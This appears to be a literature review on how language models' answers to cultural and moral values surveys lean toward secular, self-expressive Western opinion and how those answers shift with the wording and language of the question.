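*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) compared free-text and multiple-choice answers on moral judgments. The study collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models in six languages, using up to 105 short stories about acts that varied in how wrong they were. The models judged each story both in a free sentence, which another model classified, and by picking a letter that stood for a statement. The two methods largely agreed on which stories were worse, with a median correlation of 0.92.

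Their models were all still biased toward "no" when they had to start with yes or no. As a result, the share of replies that judged an act to be wrong was about 22 percentage points lower for "Was it wrong?" than for "Was it right?". Averaging over the two questions cancels out this bias.

These results are somewhat reassuring about multiple choice. But a model that replies to "Was what Finn did wrong?" with a sentence of its own is still answering a direct question about values. We can't tell from its answer which values would come through in its advice to someone arguing with their parents.

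### Comparing languages

Comparing a model's answers in English and Arabic adds more problems, starting with translation. If the Arabic question is worded slightly more strongly than the English one, the answers may differ for that reason alone. Official survey translations help by giving the model the same question that Arabic-speaking respondents got, including any mistakes in it, but they don't make that question equivalent to the English one. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) questions whether surveys can accurately compare values across diverse cultures even when the respondents are human.

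"Yes" and "no" can also mean different things in different languages. In Japanese, "yes" in reply to "Don't you agree?" normally means "That's right, I don't". Huang and colleagues always counted "yes" as agreement, then compared that score with the rest of the model's sentence. The two conflicted in 31% of replies to negative questions but only 3% of replies to plain ones. A researcher who scored only the first word would therefore mistake differences in how languages use "yes" for differences in values.

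Refusal rates may also differ by language. Suppose a model would answer an abortion question with 9 half the time and 5 half the time in both English and Arabic, but its safety training makes it withhold the 9s in Arabic. Its average would be 7 in English and 5 in Arabic, even though only its refusals differ.

The most useful check is a same-language baseline. Before concluding that Spanish changes a model's answers, researchers should measure how much rewording the English changes them. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used this check on the Political Compass, a 62-statement quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. They tested five models in English, Spanish and French, then reworded the statements by translating them into German and back.

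With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, but the difference disappeared with reworded statements in both languages. Its shift in French was larger, at 4.8 points, and more than half of it remained after the rewording. The rewording also moved four of the five models by 0.9 to 2.5 points in English alone, although part of that change could come from running the two versions in separate sessions.

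A second translation is a weaker test than rewording because it leaves the English wording unchanged. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations of the original English, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. These 12 included GPT-3.5's shift in Spanish, which had disappeared under rewording.

### What survives of the Western lean

Noise of this size makes it hard to say that a particular model is closer to Finland than to Canada, but the general lean toward self-expression is much more reliable. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expression half. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the average that Tao and colleagues had found for earlier OpenAI models. The neutral tone can't explain this lean, because the friendly and combative tones on average pushed models even further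 in the same direction.

The models agree less on the other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values. The ten models' scores ranged from −1.72, toward the traditional end, to 3.96, which is past the secular edge of the map Nguyen and Ahmad drew. The only consistent lean is toward self-expression, and it does not put every model near a real Western country.

Averaging over models removes errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error they all share. All ten models answered in English, so any bias from the language would remain in the average. They may also all have been trained to be cheerful and polite, which might raise their scores on the self-expression axis because it includes questions about happiness and trust.

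Evidence that doesn't come from surveys is therefore more useful than another survey would be. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used everyday requests instead of a questionnaire and checked which values each set of four replies reflected. On average, at least one of the four replies reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and survival values 30% of the time. This fits the lean toward secular, self-expressive values.

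### What a sound measurement would include

A careful study would fix its questions, prompts and scores in advance, as Khan and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can pick the most striking result afterwards. It would keep the survey's wording for the questions, vary the instructions around them, reverse the answer options in half the prompts, and report refusals separately. Ten items, 30 instructions, two orders and ten replies to each prompt would produce 6,000 replies per model in each language. This is feasible, since Asseri and Asseri collected 288,000 from a single model.

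A reliable comparison between languages would use the official translations of the questions, reword them within each language, and count a difference between languages only if it is clearly larger than the changes caused by rewording. Results are easier to interpret for languages spoken mainly in one country, which is why *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) used languages such as Amharic and Indonesian rather than Spanish.

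Researchers should report results with a margin of error and a human comparison, such as the distance between Britain and the United States on the same score. Nguyen and Ahmad also advise leaving out any item whose ratio is above 1. That would remove a median of four of the ten items per model. A model can't be placed on the map without all ten, so researchers who followed this advice would have to compare models and countries question by question. They should also put some of those questions to the model as ordinary requests for advice, to see whether its open-ended answers favor the same values.

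## Whose values do models express when asked in English?

When researchers ask in English and name no country, most chatbots answer survey questions most like people in rich countries, mainly in north-western Europe and the English-speaking world. The resemblance is strongest on questions about sex and gender, and much weaker on some others. Models built in China mostly show the same pattern. The label "Western" fits only roughly, because people in some countries usually considered Western give answers far from the models'.

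### The first studies

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models the questions in the World Values Survey and collected 1,000 replies to each. They compared the replies on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's replies were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

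They then calculated how strongly each country's average answers correlated with the model's, and compared the results with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States. Across 49 countries, the two measures had a correlation of −0.70, so the model tended to resemble culturally distant countries less. But wealth predicted the resemblance at least as well. The resemblance had a correlation of 0.85 with both income per person and the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

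Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested an Anthropic model on GlobalOpinionQA, their set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of each country's respondents who chose it. The model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

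A model's answers can be more similar to one country's than to any other's and still be far from them. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model was closest to the Americans, but still about 40 percentage points away.

Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models the cultural map's ten questions and measured each model's distance from 107 countries and territories. The table shows the nearest and furthest countries or territories for four of the models.

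| Model | Nearest | Furthest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14, Libya 5.04, Ghana 4.99 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19, Moldova 4.17, Tunisia 4.11 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34, Libya 4.22, Tunisia 4.16 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10, Libya 4.00, Ghana 3.95 |

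The United States does not appear in the "nearest" column, although OpenAI is an American company. All five models leaned toward self-expression, but they varied more on the axis from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. (That difference must be small, since both were within half a unit of Switzerland and so at most 0.73 units from each other.)

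### What "Western" covers

Psychologists often use the abbreviation WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, scored countries separately on each of these five traits. "Western" was a yes-or-no score based on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. For the other four, they used average years of schooling, an index of manufacturing, income per person and a rating of political rights. They then checked whether a model's survey answers most resembled those from high-scoring countries.

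Of the five models tested, GPT-3.5 matched WEIRD countries most closely, particularly on the Western and Democratic scores. BLOOM, the 46-language model, matched them least, particularly on the Western and Industrialized scores. It is hard to say which of the five WEIRD traits matters most, because rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic.

Their classification counts every European Union (EU) country as Western but not Chile. Yet when Liu and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 66 countries, Chile came second, just behind the United States. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a Ghent University study of ten recent models and 30 countries (29 in Europe, plus Israel), Bulgaria, an EU member, came last.

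Chile scores high partly because its answers are typical. Liu and colleagues also measured how close each country was to the average of all human answers, and Chile was even closer to that average than to DeepSeek-R1. So were Slovakia and Mongolia, which ranked third and fourth. A model that gave average answers would therefore score well with all three. The United States was about as close to DeepSeek-R1 as to the average, and some other developed countries were closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to the average. The countries that a model resembles more than their closeness to the average would predict are a better guide to its lean than the raw ranking.

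### Newer models and Chinese models

Later models still lean toward self-expression. In Nguyen and Ahmad's replication, the four Chinese models that they could place on the map scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on that axis, well within the range of the six American and European models (0.88 to 6.05). These positions are imprecise, but there is no sign that the Chinese models formed a separate group.

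DeepSeek-R1 was not close to China in Liu and colleagues' study either. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.854 with Germany and 0.817 with China, one of the six countries it matched least. GPT-5 scored 0.883 with Germany and 0.835 with China, so the American model was slightly closer to Chinese opinion than the Chinese model was.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 WVS items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item moral foundations questionnaire on how much people care about values such as loyalty and preventing harm. They compared the models' English answers with those of Americans and the models' Chinese answers with those of Chinese people. Asking in Chinese ought to have helped the models match Chinese people's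 answers.

All 20 models were still more like the Americans. On the WVS items, the average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than the similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. (The WVS comparison left out five models, including GPT-4o, that always refused some items.) The result is surprising because the Chinese government requires the country's models to embody socialist values.

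Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, also found that Chinese models were closer to American survey scores than to Chinese ones. However, they told every model to play an average person from a named country, so the study tested imitation rather than default values.

Some results point the other way. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models' positions on debate statements with Hofstede's country scores. Alibaba's Qwen matched China on every dimension. DeepSeek looked more American, with low acceptance of hierarchy and the highest indulgence score of any model tested. Models from the same country can therefore differ considerably, and testing only Qwen would have led to a different conclusion than testing only DeepSeek.

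*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had models vote on 5,555 contested United Nations resolutions. GPT-5's votes were closest to those of Timor-Leste, followed by Seychelles and Cabo Verde, and Claude Sonnet and Gemini were also closest to small states. These matches mostly reflect how readily each model votes "yes". GPT-5 voted "yes" 97.3% of the time, and the countries it matched also vote "yes" very often. DeepSeek voted "no" more often than "yes", and its closest match was South Sudan. UN votes also record governments' foreign policy, which may have little to do with their citizens' views on God or divorce.

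### Answers beyond every country's average

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 each of 55 WVS items five times and compared its answers with the averages of 90 countries. The selection favoured items on which countries differ most. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and most weakly with those of Libya (0.28). The United States came 14th at 0.77, though its margin of error overlaps with Germany's.

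Of the 47 items with enough usable answers, Claude was outside the range of all 90 national averages on 31. Some examples:

| Item | Scale | Claude | Lowest and highest national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Sex before marriage is justifiable | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12 to 8.83 |
| The death penalty is justifiable | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Parents beating children is justifiable | 1–10 | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 |
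| Men make better leaders (4 = strongly disagree) | 1–4 | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
| More equal incomes (1) or more incentives for effort (10) | 1–10 | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |

Claude's answers are more extreme than any national average, but they are not necessarily rare among individuals. Most of the answers are at the end of the scale, and a country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10. A Danish respondent who answers 10 on homosexuality is as far outside the range of national averages as Claude is, and there may be many such respondents. The income item is more striking, because Claude's answer of 2 is not at the end of the scale and even the most egalitarian country averages more than two points higher.

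Claude gave moderate answers to some questions, rating both casual sex and prostitution a 5. Its overall score on the axis from traditional to secular values was also moderate, close to Germany's, but on self-expression it scored just above Denmark, the highest-scoring country.

Claude looks less unusual in other studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-lowest self-expression score of the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the map, and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to choose the middle of the scale in the Ghent study. Both are later versions, which may explain some of the difference, but the choice of questions also affects the results. The map's self-expression axis covers more than tolerance, while eight of Pourdavood's items are only about whether one would object to having various groups as neighbours. Claude accepted every group for which it gave an answer.

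Pourdavood also rewrote the items as requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his son comes out as gay. A separate instance of the same Claude model graded 715 replies, most of them to users who mentioned their country. On gender and family, 80% of the replies clearly recommended one side. On moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, only 13% did, while 76% presented several views and leaned toward one. Claude's ordinary advice therefore reflects its values, though a user might not notice them on the most contested subjects.

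### Which questions carry the lean

Haslett and colleagues removed the WVS items one at a time to see which ones made models resemble Americans more than Chinese people. The item on homosexuality had the largest effect, and removing it narrowed the gap by about a tenth. The items on corporal punishment, casual sex and wrongly claiming government benefits came next. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, but less accepting of corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits, so permissiveness alone doesn't explain the resemblance.

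Abortion and divorce contributed less, at around 3% of the gap each. Models aren't necessarily neutral about abortion, since several refused to answer that question, and a comparison with two countries can only identify subjects on which those countries disagree.

Refusals hide much of what a model might otherwise express about religion. Claude readily disagreed that men make better leaders but often declined to say whether it believed in God, heaven or hell. Nguyen and Ahmad placed ten models on the map's traditional-to-secular axis, which covers several subjects besides religion. Four fell on the traditional side, with GPT-4o-mini the furthest from the secular end. A model's answers can therefore be very tolerant of homosexuality without being consistently secular.

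The evidence on authority is mixed. Claude strongly opposed military rule and the idea that citizens should obey their rulers. On the moral foundations questionnaire, however, the questions about authority and loyalty brought the models relatively closer to Chinese respondents. The models' American lean on that questionnaire came from the questions about caring for others and preventing harm, which Americans and models rated much higher than Chinese respondents did. Removing those questions closed about a third of the gap.

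### Western countries, or certain people everywhere?

A model might resemble Swedes because they are Swedish, or because many of them are well educated and not religious. If the second explanation is right, the model should also resemble educated, secular people in Bulgaria or Egypt. National averages can't show which explanation is right. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier research that found model opinions closest to those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people, which is some reason to take the second explanation seriously.

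*People Are Not Just Their Countries* tested this with the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 2023 and 2024. The Ghent researchers put 47 of its questions, on subjects such as trust, climate change and gay rights, to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. They asked each question 20 times in English and took the most common answer. For every respondent and every question, they calculated

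alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of options)

and averaged it over the questions that all the models had answered. If a question has five options and a person is one step away from the model, the alignment is 0.8.

Swedes had the highest average alignment and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.090. If every question had five options, this would mean that the typical Swede was almost half a step closer to the models on each one. Differences between kinds of people were smaller but still substantial:

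- Protestants were 0.051 closer than Muslims, who had the lowest alignment of any social group in the study.
- People who felt most comfortable on their household income were 0.039 closer than those who found it hardest to manage.
- Alignment rose with education and was higher in white-collar occupations.
- More religious people had lower alignment. This may be partly because the survey asks about gay rights, which most of the models either supported or refused to discuss.

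However, the models aligned more closely with people living on farms or in the countryside than with any other residential group, including city dwellers.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's alignment. Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much as country or less. Country and social characteristics combined explained the most, up to 42.8%. That still left more than half of the variation unexplained, so nationality and social position are a poor guide to how closely a model will match a particular person.

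The differences between countries hardly shrank when the data were reweighted to give every country roughly the same social make-up. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. The effects of education, income and religion also seemed to be much the same across countries. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Models tend to be closer to an educated, non-religious Bulgarian than to other Bulgarians, and closer still to a Swede with the same background. The survey covers only Europe and Israel, so whether this holds in Egypt or Nigeria is unknown.

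How much country matters also depends on which questions are used to measure values. In twenty-one of the questions, respondents rate how similar they are to an imaginary person. These questions measure broad personal priorities rather than opinions on public issues. On these questions alone, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less than the social characteristics did. A study with questions mostly about homosexuality and military rule will therefore tend to find a larger gap between countries than one with questions about what kind of person someone wants to be.

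## Do a model's values change with the language of the question?

Most of the evidence that models' values lean Western comes from questions in English. Many people write to chatbots in other languages, and a model that answered differently in Hindi might lean Western only for users who write in English.

A model's answers can be checked for consistency and closeness. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer in every language. Its answer in a particular language is close if it resembles what speakers of that language think. Suppose a model rates the justifiability of abortion 7 in English, and people in some country rate it 3 on average. If the model answers 5 in that country's language, it is inconsistent but closer to their view. If it answers 9, it is equally inconsistent but further from their view. If it answers 7, it is consistent but no closer.

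Models' answers change with the language, though much more on some questions than on others. The changes sometimes bring the answers a little closer to the opinions of that language's speakers, but answers in Arabic and Hindi still resemble American opinion far more than Egyptian or Indian opinion.

### Early tests

Durmus and colleagues, who built GlobalOpinionQA, ran one of the first tests of this on a chatbot. They machine-translated their survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, as Labat and colleagues note, and compared the model's answers with those of people in the matching countries. Asking in a country's language did not consistently bring the model's answers closer to those of people there. Asking in English and telling the model which country to answer for could bring them closer, although Durmus and colleagues warned that this can produce stereotypes.

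*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) describes a simpler test by Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, who studied XLM-R and two similar models in 13 languages. These models fill gaps in text, so the researchers rewrote survey questions as sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and checked whether each model gave a higher probability to "important" or "unimportant". The models' answers differed between languages, but the differences didn't match those in people's survey answers. Another team repeated the experiment with mT5 and found only weak correlations with people's answers.

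The XLM-R model tested here had no assistant training, but its answers still varied with the language, so post-training can't be the only source of such variation.

### The same questions in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's own study is much larger. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they gave ten models (including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1) 63 survey items, 39 from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire. They paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Portuguese with Brazil, and had first-language speakers check the translated prompts. They collected 12 replies for each prompt and model, 332,640 in total.

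Their analysis compares three kinds of prompt:

- in the local language, telling the model to answer as a human
- in the local language, telling it to answer as a person from the country
- in English, telling it to answer as a person from the country

(They also tried giving no such instruction, but then the models sometimes answered as machines. GPT-4 occasionally rated leisure time "not at all important" on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.)

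To measure how much the answers varied, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté calculated a coefficient of variation for each question. This is the standard deviation of the 11 average answers divided by their mean, so 0 means all 11 were the same. On the WVS items, it averaged 0.16 when only the language changed and 0.18 when only the named country changed. On Hofstede's items, the language had the larger effect, at 0.21 compared with 0.15. Switching the language can therefore change a model's answers about as much as asking it to play a different nationality.

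Rigouts Terryn and Bulté then checked whether the answers moved in the right direction. If Egyptians rate religion as more important than Germans do, a model that tracks its users' cultures should rate it higher in Arabic than in German. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' 11 answers and the 11 countries' averages. They did the same for Hofstede's six dimensions.

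| What changed between prompts | WVS items | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Language and named country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Named country only, always in English | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language of the question changed the answers considerably, but little of this variation followed the differences between countries. When the prompt named a nationality, such as "an Egyptian person", the answers matched that country's values less closely in the country's language, here Arabic, than in English. The language seems to add changes that have little to do with the country's values and partly hide the effect of naming the country.

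### Where the language matters and where it doesn't

The results differ greatly from question to question, which the averages don't show. The table uses the coefficient of variation to compare how much people's answers vary across countries with how much the models' answers vary across languages.

| Question | People, across countries | Models, across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.59 | 0.10 |
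| Is sex before marriage justifiable? | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Is suicide justifiable? | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| How important is religion in your life? | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| How important is it to know about science in daily life? | 0.22 | 0.42 |

(Survey organisers did not ask about homosexuality or sex before marriage in Egypt, so the figures for people on those two questions leave it out.)

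Changing the language shifts the models' answers a lot but reflects little about culture, partly because it shifts answers to some questions on which countries hardly differ. On science, the models varied about twice as much as people do, and their variation did not track the countries' average answers (correlation −0.10). Homosexuality divides countries more than any other question here, but the models rated it as highly justifiable in most settings, whatever the language.

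A small change can still point the right way. The three questions on which the language tracked opinion best were casual sex (0.62), the importance of religion (0.55) and sex before marriage (0.54). The models' answers on premarital sex varied only a quarter as much as people's, but they tended to be more permissive in the languages of the more permissive countries. (Official translations can contribute to this. The German questionnaire, for example, describes casual sex as sex with frequently changing partners.)

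Labat and colleagues found a similar division among European survey questions. They asked whether a multilingual model expresses the same opinions in every language, as a polyglot would, or different opinions in each, like a group of separate speakers. They built a corpus of 142 questions from the European Values Study in eight languages, including Czech and Spanish, using only the survey's human translations. They put ten of the questions to more than thirty open models. Most models' answers were too unstable for a difference between languages to mean much, so they put another 14 questions only to the seven models with the most stable answers.

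All seven gave language-specific answers to some questions and the same answer in every language to others, so neither the polyglot nor the multitude describes them well. The researchers measured the spread of each model's answers with Shannon entropy, after sorting them into agree, neutral and disagree:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of replies in each of the three groups. H is 0 when every reply falls in the same group and 1.585 when the three groups are equally large. If 95% of replies agree and 5% disagree, H is about 0.29.

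| Statement | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Men should come before women for jobs | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Same-sex couples make good parents | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Having children is a duty | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| Work should come before leisure | 1.56 | 1.07 |

These figures cover all eight languages and every order of the answer options, so a low figure means that the languages agree. A high figure could come from the order of the options rather than from disagreement between languages, so Labat and colleagues had to look at each language separately to find the language-specific answers.

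The language of the question made little difference to answers about homosexuality, both in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study and for the two models in the table above. Homosexuality is also one of the subjects on which models' English answers differ most from those of traditional societies. Asking about it in Arabic probably won't produce a more traditional answer.

### Closer to whom?

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared whole sets of answers, using 23 WVS items on which countries or models differ enough for a correlation to be meaningful. Each row of the table covers one language. The first two columns of numbers give the correlation with the answers of people in the country where most of the language's speakers live or, for Arabic, with those of Egyptians. The last column gives the correlation with Americans' answers. The model always had to answer as "a human", with no country named.

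| Language (country) | With that country, asked in English | With that country, asked in its language | With Americans, asked in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (Egypt) | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Hindi (India) | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Turkish (Turkey) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Persian (Iran) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chinese (China) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Russian (Russia) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
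| German (Germany) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

For the first five languages, asking in the local language brought the models' answers closer to the opinions of the country's people. The improvement was small, and the models' Arabic answers still correlated more than twice as strongly with American opinion as with Egyptian opinion. In Russian and German, the answers matched local opinion slightly less well than the English answers did.

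The improvement was also not very specific to the matching language. Hindi prompts matched Chinese opinion (0.42) slightly better than Chinese prompts did, and Iranian opinion (0.37) better than Persian prompts did. Arabic prompts gave the best match for Indians and Turks. Of the 11 populations, only the Egyptians, Dutch and Americans got their best match in their own language. Many of these differences are only a few hundredths, so the exact order means little. But if models held a separate set of values for each language, we would expect the matching language to give the best match much more often.

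Egyptians, Iranians and Turks give similar survey answers, and those of Indians, Brazilians and Russians are fairly similar to theirs. Asking a model questions in Arabic, Hindi, Persian or Turkish seems to move its answers slightly toward those of this whole group, so it would be misleading to say the model adopts Indian values in Hindi and Iranian values in Persian.

In all 11 languages, the models' answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan is the only non-Western country of the four, but its survey answers correlate fairly strongly with those of the other three. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe the models' answers as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Models from American, Chinese and European companies all had this pattern.

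The language can also affect how often a model gives a usable answer. When told to answer as a human, GPT-3.5 gave a usable reply to every Hindi prompt but to only 38% of the Russian ones. GPT-4 gave usable replies to 91% of the English prompts and 36% of the Persian ones. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had to leave out the missing replies, so some of the comparisons between languages for these two models use rather different sets of answers.

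### A conflicting result

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu and colleagues found that asking models World Values Survey questions in the language of a country's questionnaire brought the models' answers closer to that country's opinions, and did so more effectively than existing steering methods.

Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, which tests a model's knowledge of public opinion more than the values it expresses, while Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had the model pick one number. Asking for percentages in Turkish strongly hints that they should describe the Turkish public. A model could use that hint to estimate Turkish opinion well and still choose much the same answer as in English when it has to pick one itself. The two studies also used different scores and models, so this is only a possible explanation for their different results.

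Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that compared four models' answers in Arabic and English with survey answers from Egypt and the United States. All four models' answers were significantly closer to the American ones, and asking in Arabic did not consistently bring them closer to the Egyptian ones.

### Does better Danish make a model more Danish?

A model might answer Danish questions like an American simply because its Danish is poor. It might miss nuances in the questions, or its training data might include too little Danish text for it to learn what Danes think. If so, the problem should shrink as models improve.

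Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They used three series of models, each spanning a range of ability: Google's Gemma (2 to 27 billion parameters), AI2's OLMo (7 to 32 billion), and successive versions of OpenAI's "turbo" models. They compared the distribution of each model's answers with WVS data and checked whether models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' opinions more closely.

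In the Gemma series, better language ability went with better cultural fit in all four languages tested. The OpenAI and OLMo series showed no consistent relationship between the two. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on improvements in language ability to improve cultural fit.

The choice of languages may have made a relationship harder to find. Models already answer much as people in the Netherlands do (the correlation for Dutch prompts in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study was 0.84), so improving their Dutch can bring them only slightly closer. A similar test in Amharic or Bengali would be more informative, because models' answers probably differ more from those of people who speak these languages. Still, a model can evidently become fluent in a language from a small share of a very large training collection without picking up the opinions of its speakers.

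### When people ask for advice

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) used 15 questions, a mix of survey questions and requests for advice. Piper paid human translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times per language.

Most answers were very similar across languages. When a parent who disapproves of homosexuality wrote that their son had just come out as gay, ChatGPT advised the parent in every language to be supportive and to reconsider their disapproval. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her and asked whether it was her fault, every model answered no in every language.

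Piper found more variation in answers to open-ended questions. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first when asked in Chinese, so ChatGPT's answer may not reflect Chinese culture. Piper points out that three replies per language are too few to tell a cultural difference from a random one.

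The clearest difference involved a user who planned to protest against new labour laws and whose sister thought it dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure the sister. In Chinese, it also reliably suggested safer alternatives, such as a lawful petition. ChatGPT readily gave advice on protesting when answering in Chinese, so the language alone can't explain why DeepSeek suggested alternatives.

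Refusals also varied by language. The models refused some borderline questions in one or two of three attempts in English, but answered them every time in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. The results in French were more like those in English.

### Ten dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a more systematic test. It presented ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?" In one, the user's family is arranging a marriage to a suitable person the user feels nothing for. In another, an eldest child has been offered a job abroad while ageing parents need support.

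Each model received the dilemmas in up to four versions:

| | No country mentioned | "I am from India" (or another country) |
|---|---|---|
| English | version 1 | version 4 |
| The user's language | version 2 | version 3 |

This came to 840 replies. Two other models scored each one from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores.

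The fairest test of language compares versions 3 and 4, because both name the same country and only the language differs. These are the changes when the user wrote in the local language instead of English:

| Model | Change in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 (more collectivist) | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 (more individualist) | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 (more individualist) | 0.097 |

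The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the language had no effect. Jeripity Venkata overstates the contrast between the models by counting Claude's and Gemini's changes as real and describing GPT-5.4 as unaffected by language. GPT-5.4's change was two thirds the size of Gemini's, and a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is zero. Testing three models also gives three chances of a false positive. A standard correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which makes Claude's result borderline and Gemini's clearly non-significant.

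The scoring adds further doubt, because the two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.575 and the judges had to rate replies to both Hindi and English prompts on the same scale. The dilemmas were also machine translations.

When the country was left out, however, all three models were more collectivist in the local languages than in English. But the judges scored all the English replies as advice to an American, and the others as advice to an Indian, a Russian and so on. Knowing the country could have influenced their scores.

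It is harder to say whether any of these shifts brought a model closer to its users. Jeripity Venkata compared the advice with WVS averages and found Claude 0.89 points too individualist overall. On that measure, its move toward collectivism was a small improvement in most countries. However, the conversion of the survey averages to the five-point scale puts Nigeria at exactly 1 on divorce and Japan at exactly 5. Real national averages are unlikely to be that extreme, so the size of the gap is not reliable.

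### Why models might move in different directions

If Claude and Gemini really do respond to language in opposite ways, one possible explanation is that a language and a country's name draw on different training text. Much of the English text about India comes from outsiders and may dwell on arranged marriages and family duty, whereas Hindi text comes mostly from Indians, who also write about office politics and football. A model given the sentence "I am from India" in English might offer advice that fits the outsiders' picture. The same sentence in Hindi might evoke that picture less strongly and lead to more individualist advice.

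Models do have national stereotypes. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté told Llama to answer as a Russian, it sometimes began with the word "Comrade". Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Gemini's advice also changed the most in Jeripity Venkata's audit when an English prompt named a country, as we would expect if a softened stereotype caused the change.

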